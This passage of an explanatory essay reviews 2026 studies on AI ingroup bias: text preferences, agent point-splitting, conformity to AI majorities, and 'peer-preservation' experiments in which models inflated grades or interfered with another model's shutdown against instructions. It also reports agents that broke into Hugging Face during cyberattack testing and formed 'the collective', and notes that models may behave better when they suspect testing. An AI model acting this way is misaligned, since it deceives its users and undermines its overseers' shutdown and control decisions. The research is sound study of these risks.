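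| Who chose | Product description by GPT-4 | Paper abstract by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Human assistants | 28% | 60% |

The human percentages include the times when the assistants had no preference. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models discriminated against human authors in the product experiment. They consider the result for papers inconclusive, because people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better.

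Nobody told the models which texts humans had written, so the models were probably responding to style. Llama comes from a different company than GPT-4 but preferred GPT-4's product descriptions as strongly as GPT-4 did, which suggests that models prefer similar prose. Preferring a style is different from being loyal to whoever writes in it. The preference could still harm people, since a shopkeeper who writes his own advertisements might lose sales to one who uses a model.

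### Dividing points with humans

An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, often with a memory of what it has done. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents a version of the task that Tajfel had set his schoolboys, again with 13 pairs of payments to choose from. This time, one recipient could gain points only if the other lost some. The researchers varied whether each extra point for one recipient took two points, one point or half a point from the other.

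When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group at all three trade-offs, even at the steepest, where doing so lowered the total number of points. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared, and the agents chose pairs near the middle, much as they did when both recipients belonged to the same group.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents' behaviour reflects a tendency to favour their own group, learned from human writing, and a learned norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains that tendency. The norm depends on the agent believing it is dealing with a human, and the researchers found that the bias could return when agents doubted this. Anyone who can change what an agent believes about the people it deals with may therefore be able to weaken those people's protection against this bias.

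The result is evidence that the third premise doesn't describe these agents, since they showed less bias between AIs and humans than between arbitrary groups of AIs. But the agents had nothing to gain for themselves, and telling them that the others were human may also have revealed which answer the experimenters would approve of. Agents that share an underlying model also aren't independent in the way 64 people are.

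### Whose wrong answer a model accepts

Favouring a group can also mean trusting its members more. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can run, on nine tasks ranging from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles. Each model saw seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The researchers measured conformity as how often the model gave up the answer it had chosen alone and adopted the wrong one.

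When groups weren't mentioned, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told the models which groups they and the other participants belonged to. The groups were either AIs and humans, different model families, or Blue and Green.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
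| Two model families | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models trusted a majority of AIs more than a majority of unlabelled participants, but did not trust a human majority significantly more or less. They trusted participants of the other colour, and models from another family, much less than humans. The models were less partisan than the people in a similar 1990 experiment, whose conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong answers came from their own group and fell to 8% when they came from another group.

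Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did not show this suspicion towards humans. Training rewards models for deferring to people, and this may outweigh any distrust of outsiders. Or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, in which case labelling them as human would change little.

When a wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, an ally from the other group who gave the right answer raised average conformity across the three kinds of group to 21.4%. The rise was smallest for AIs and humans, but it is a concern for anyone who expects a single human to correct a group of AIs.

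When the models reasoned step by step before answering, conformity to unlabelled participants fell to 6.7%, and most group effects were no longer statistically significant. A small bias remained between Blue and Green, and an ally from the model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority from the other group. This suggests that much of the bias comes from answering without working through the problem. The experiment also measured trust rather than concern. A model might follow other AIs because it judges them to be better at logic puzzles, without caring more about them than about people.

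Which group a model favours can also depend on the character it is playing. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned models personalities and showed them conflicting answers from two other characters, one with a similar personality and one with a different one. The models accepted wrong answers more often from the similar character, and the gap grew with the similarity. Hiding the personality descriptions largely removed the gap. All the characters were AIs playing people, so the experiment can't show a preference for AIs over humans. But if a description in the prompt determines which group a model identifies with, it could make the model identify with humans as easily as with AIs.

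### Protecting a colleague

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) seemed to provide stronger evidence of loyalty between AIs. The researchers gave eight leading models office tasks that, done properly, would lead to another model being shut down, such as grading work by the other model that was too poor to pass. All eight sometimes protected the other model in violation of their instructions, for instance by raising its grade or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative in the past, at rates of up to 99%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, who led the research, as saying that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model.

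The models put the interests of another AI above what their users had asked for, but the result doesn't show that they favoured it because it was an AI. A person might also raise the grade of a colleague who had always helped him.

Another team repeated the experiment with five of the eight models and found the same general pattern, although the rates sometimes differed considerably. They then replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept the history of cooperation the same. The four models they tested this way did not differ significantly in how much they protected the human and the AI. This looks more like reciprocity, or reluctance to harm anyone the model has a relationship with, than a special loyalty to AIs. Some models openly refused the task on the grounds that shutting the other model down would be wrong.

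The replication doesn't prove that the models cared equally about humans and AI systems. With 50 runs in each condition and rates near one half, a single comparison could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points. Losing a job and being shut down are also different harms. If a model regarded shutdown as something like death, protecting both equally would mean that it gave humans more weight, because it broke the rules just as often to save a person from a smaller loss. It would have given AI systems more weight if it regarded shutdown as a pause that an engineer could undo.

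A more direct test would be to make a model choose between an AI and a human. Potter's team designed one in the follow-up *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, where a server has room for either another model or files belonging to a human named Sarah Chen. The model being tested has played 47 rounds of trust games with each, and both have a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, so reciprocity can't explain a preference for one over the other. But the stakes are unequal, because Sarah would lose research data or personal documents, such as her visa papers, whereas the other model would lose everything. Someone with no loyalty to AIs might still save the model for that reason.

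The standard prompt told models to develop their own plan and that they needed no permission to complete the task. Because this passage could encourage models to act independently, Potter's team included a version without it. They also compared the other model with a large customer database, to check whether models simply save anything that looks valuable.

### Agents that called themselves a collective

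Most of these experiments assigned models to a group or gave them a history with a partner. In July 2026, AI agents seem to have formed a group without being told to. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents with separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into a message board, exchanged discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals.

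The agents also developed a shared identity. According to Soffer and colleagues, who cite the investigations, they called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to follow the group's norms, and even to die bravely for the group.

This is the best evidence so far that AIs can come to act as an ingroup outside an experiment on group bias. The agents exchanged information and took on common goals, which also helped Sherif's boys become friends. But "the collective" apparently meant the agents working together, not AIs in general, and nothing in these descriptions suggests that they attacked Hugging Face because its staff were human. A group can still harm outsiders without hostility towards them, as Halevy's players did when it was the only way to help their own side. Fiction has many machine swarms and collectives, which may also have influenced the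 agents' language.

### How models weigh animals

A model's treatment of animals shows which human moral boundaries it has learned. Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) that models reliably recognized statements that discriminated against animals but rarely condemned them. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people on questionnaires, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals when they had to choose. They often justified harming farm animals but refused to justify harming other animals. Models trained on human writing seem to have learned to treat farm animals such as pigs differently from animals such as dogs, much as people do.

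The models' preference for humans may depend on humans' mental abilities. When a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for either, and they tended to favour a more capable animal over a less capable human. Jotautaitė and colleagues consider this interpretation tentative. If it is right, a model that gives more weight to more capable minds could favour AIs over humans once AIs surpassed them, even without any bias towards AIs as such.

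### From these models to more capable ones

The third premise therefore doesn't describe current models well. They take on group loyalties easily, but the distinction between AIs and humans doesn't seem to affect their behaviour more than other group distinctions do, and in several tests it had less effect. Whenever humans were an outgroup, the models treated them about as well as they treated neutral participants or members of a single group.

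The behaviour of more capable systems is much harder to predict. In the replication of Potter's experiment, larger models in one family generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did, though not with every increase in size. Longer reasoning increased protection in one model and reduced it in two others. Reasoning removed most of the bias in Soffer's experiment, but that task had a correct answer, and a choice between the interests of humans and AIs may not have one.

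If a learned norm protects humans, its strength depends on training. Hu's team could raise or lower group bias by changing which sentences a model learned from, and developers who reward agents for winning might weaken a norm that makes winning harder. A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested than when it has real power. None of these experiments offered a model control over resources that humans could not take back, which is the situation the argument is about.

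Tests of single models can also miss what happens when many interact. Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 100 simple agents with the arbitrary labels A and B, and made some of them react more favourably to messages from their own group. Depending on how strong and how common this bias was, the population could split into two camps that trusted only their own members, or into camps unrelated to the labels. The model is theoretical, and its agents were far simpler than those that attacked Hugging Face. But it shows why a company could find only a slight bias when testing one agent and still fail to predict how a thousand would behave together.
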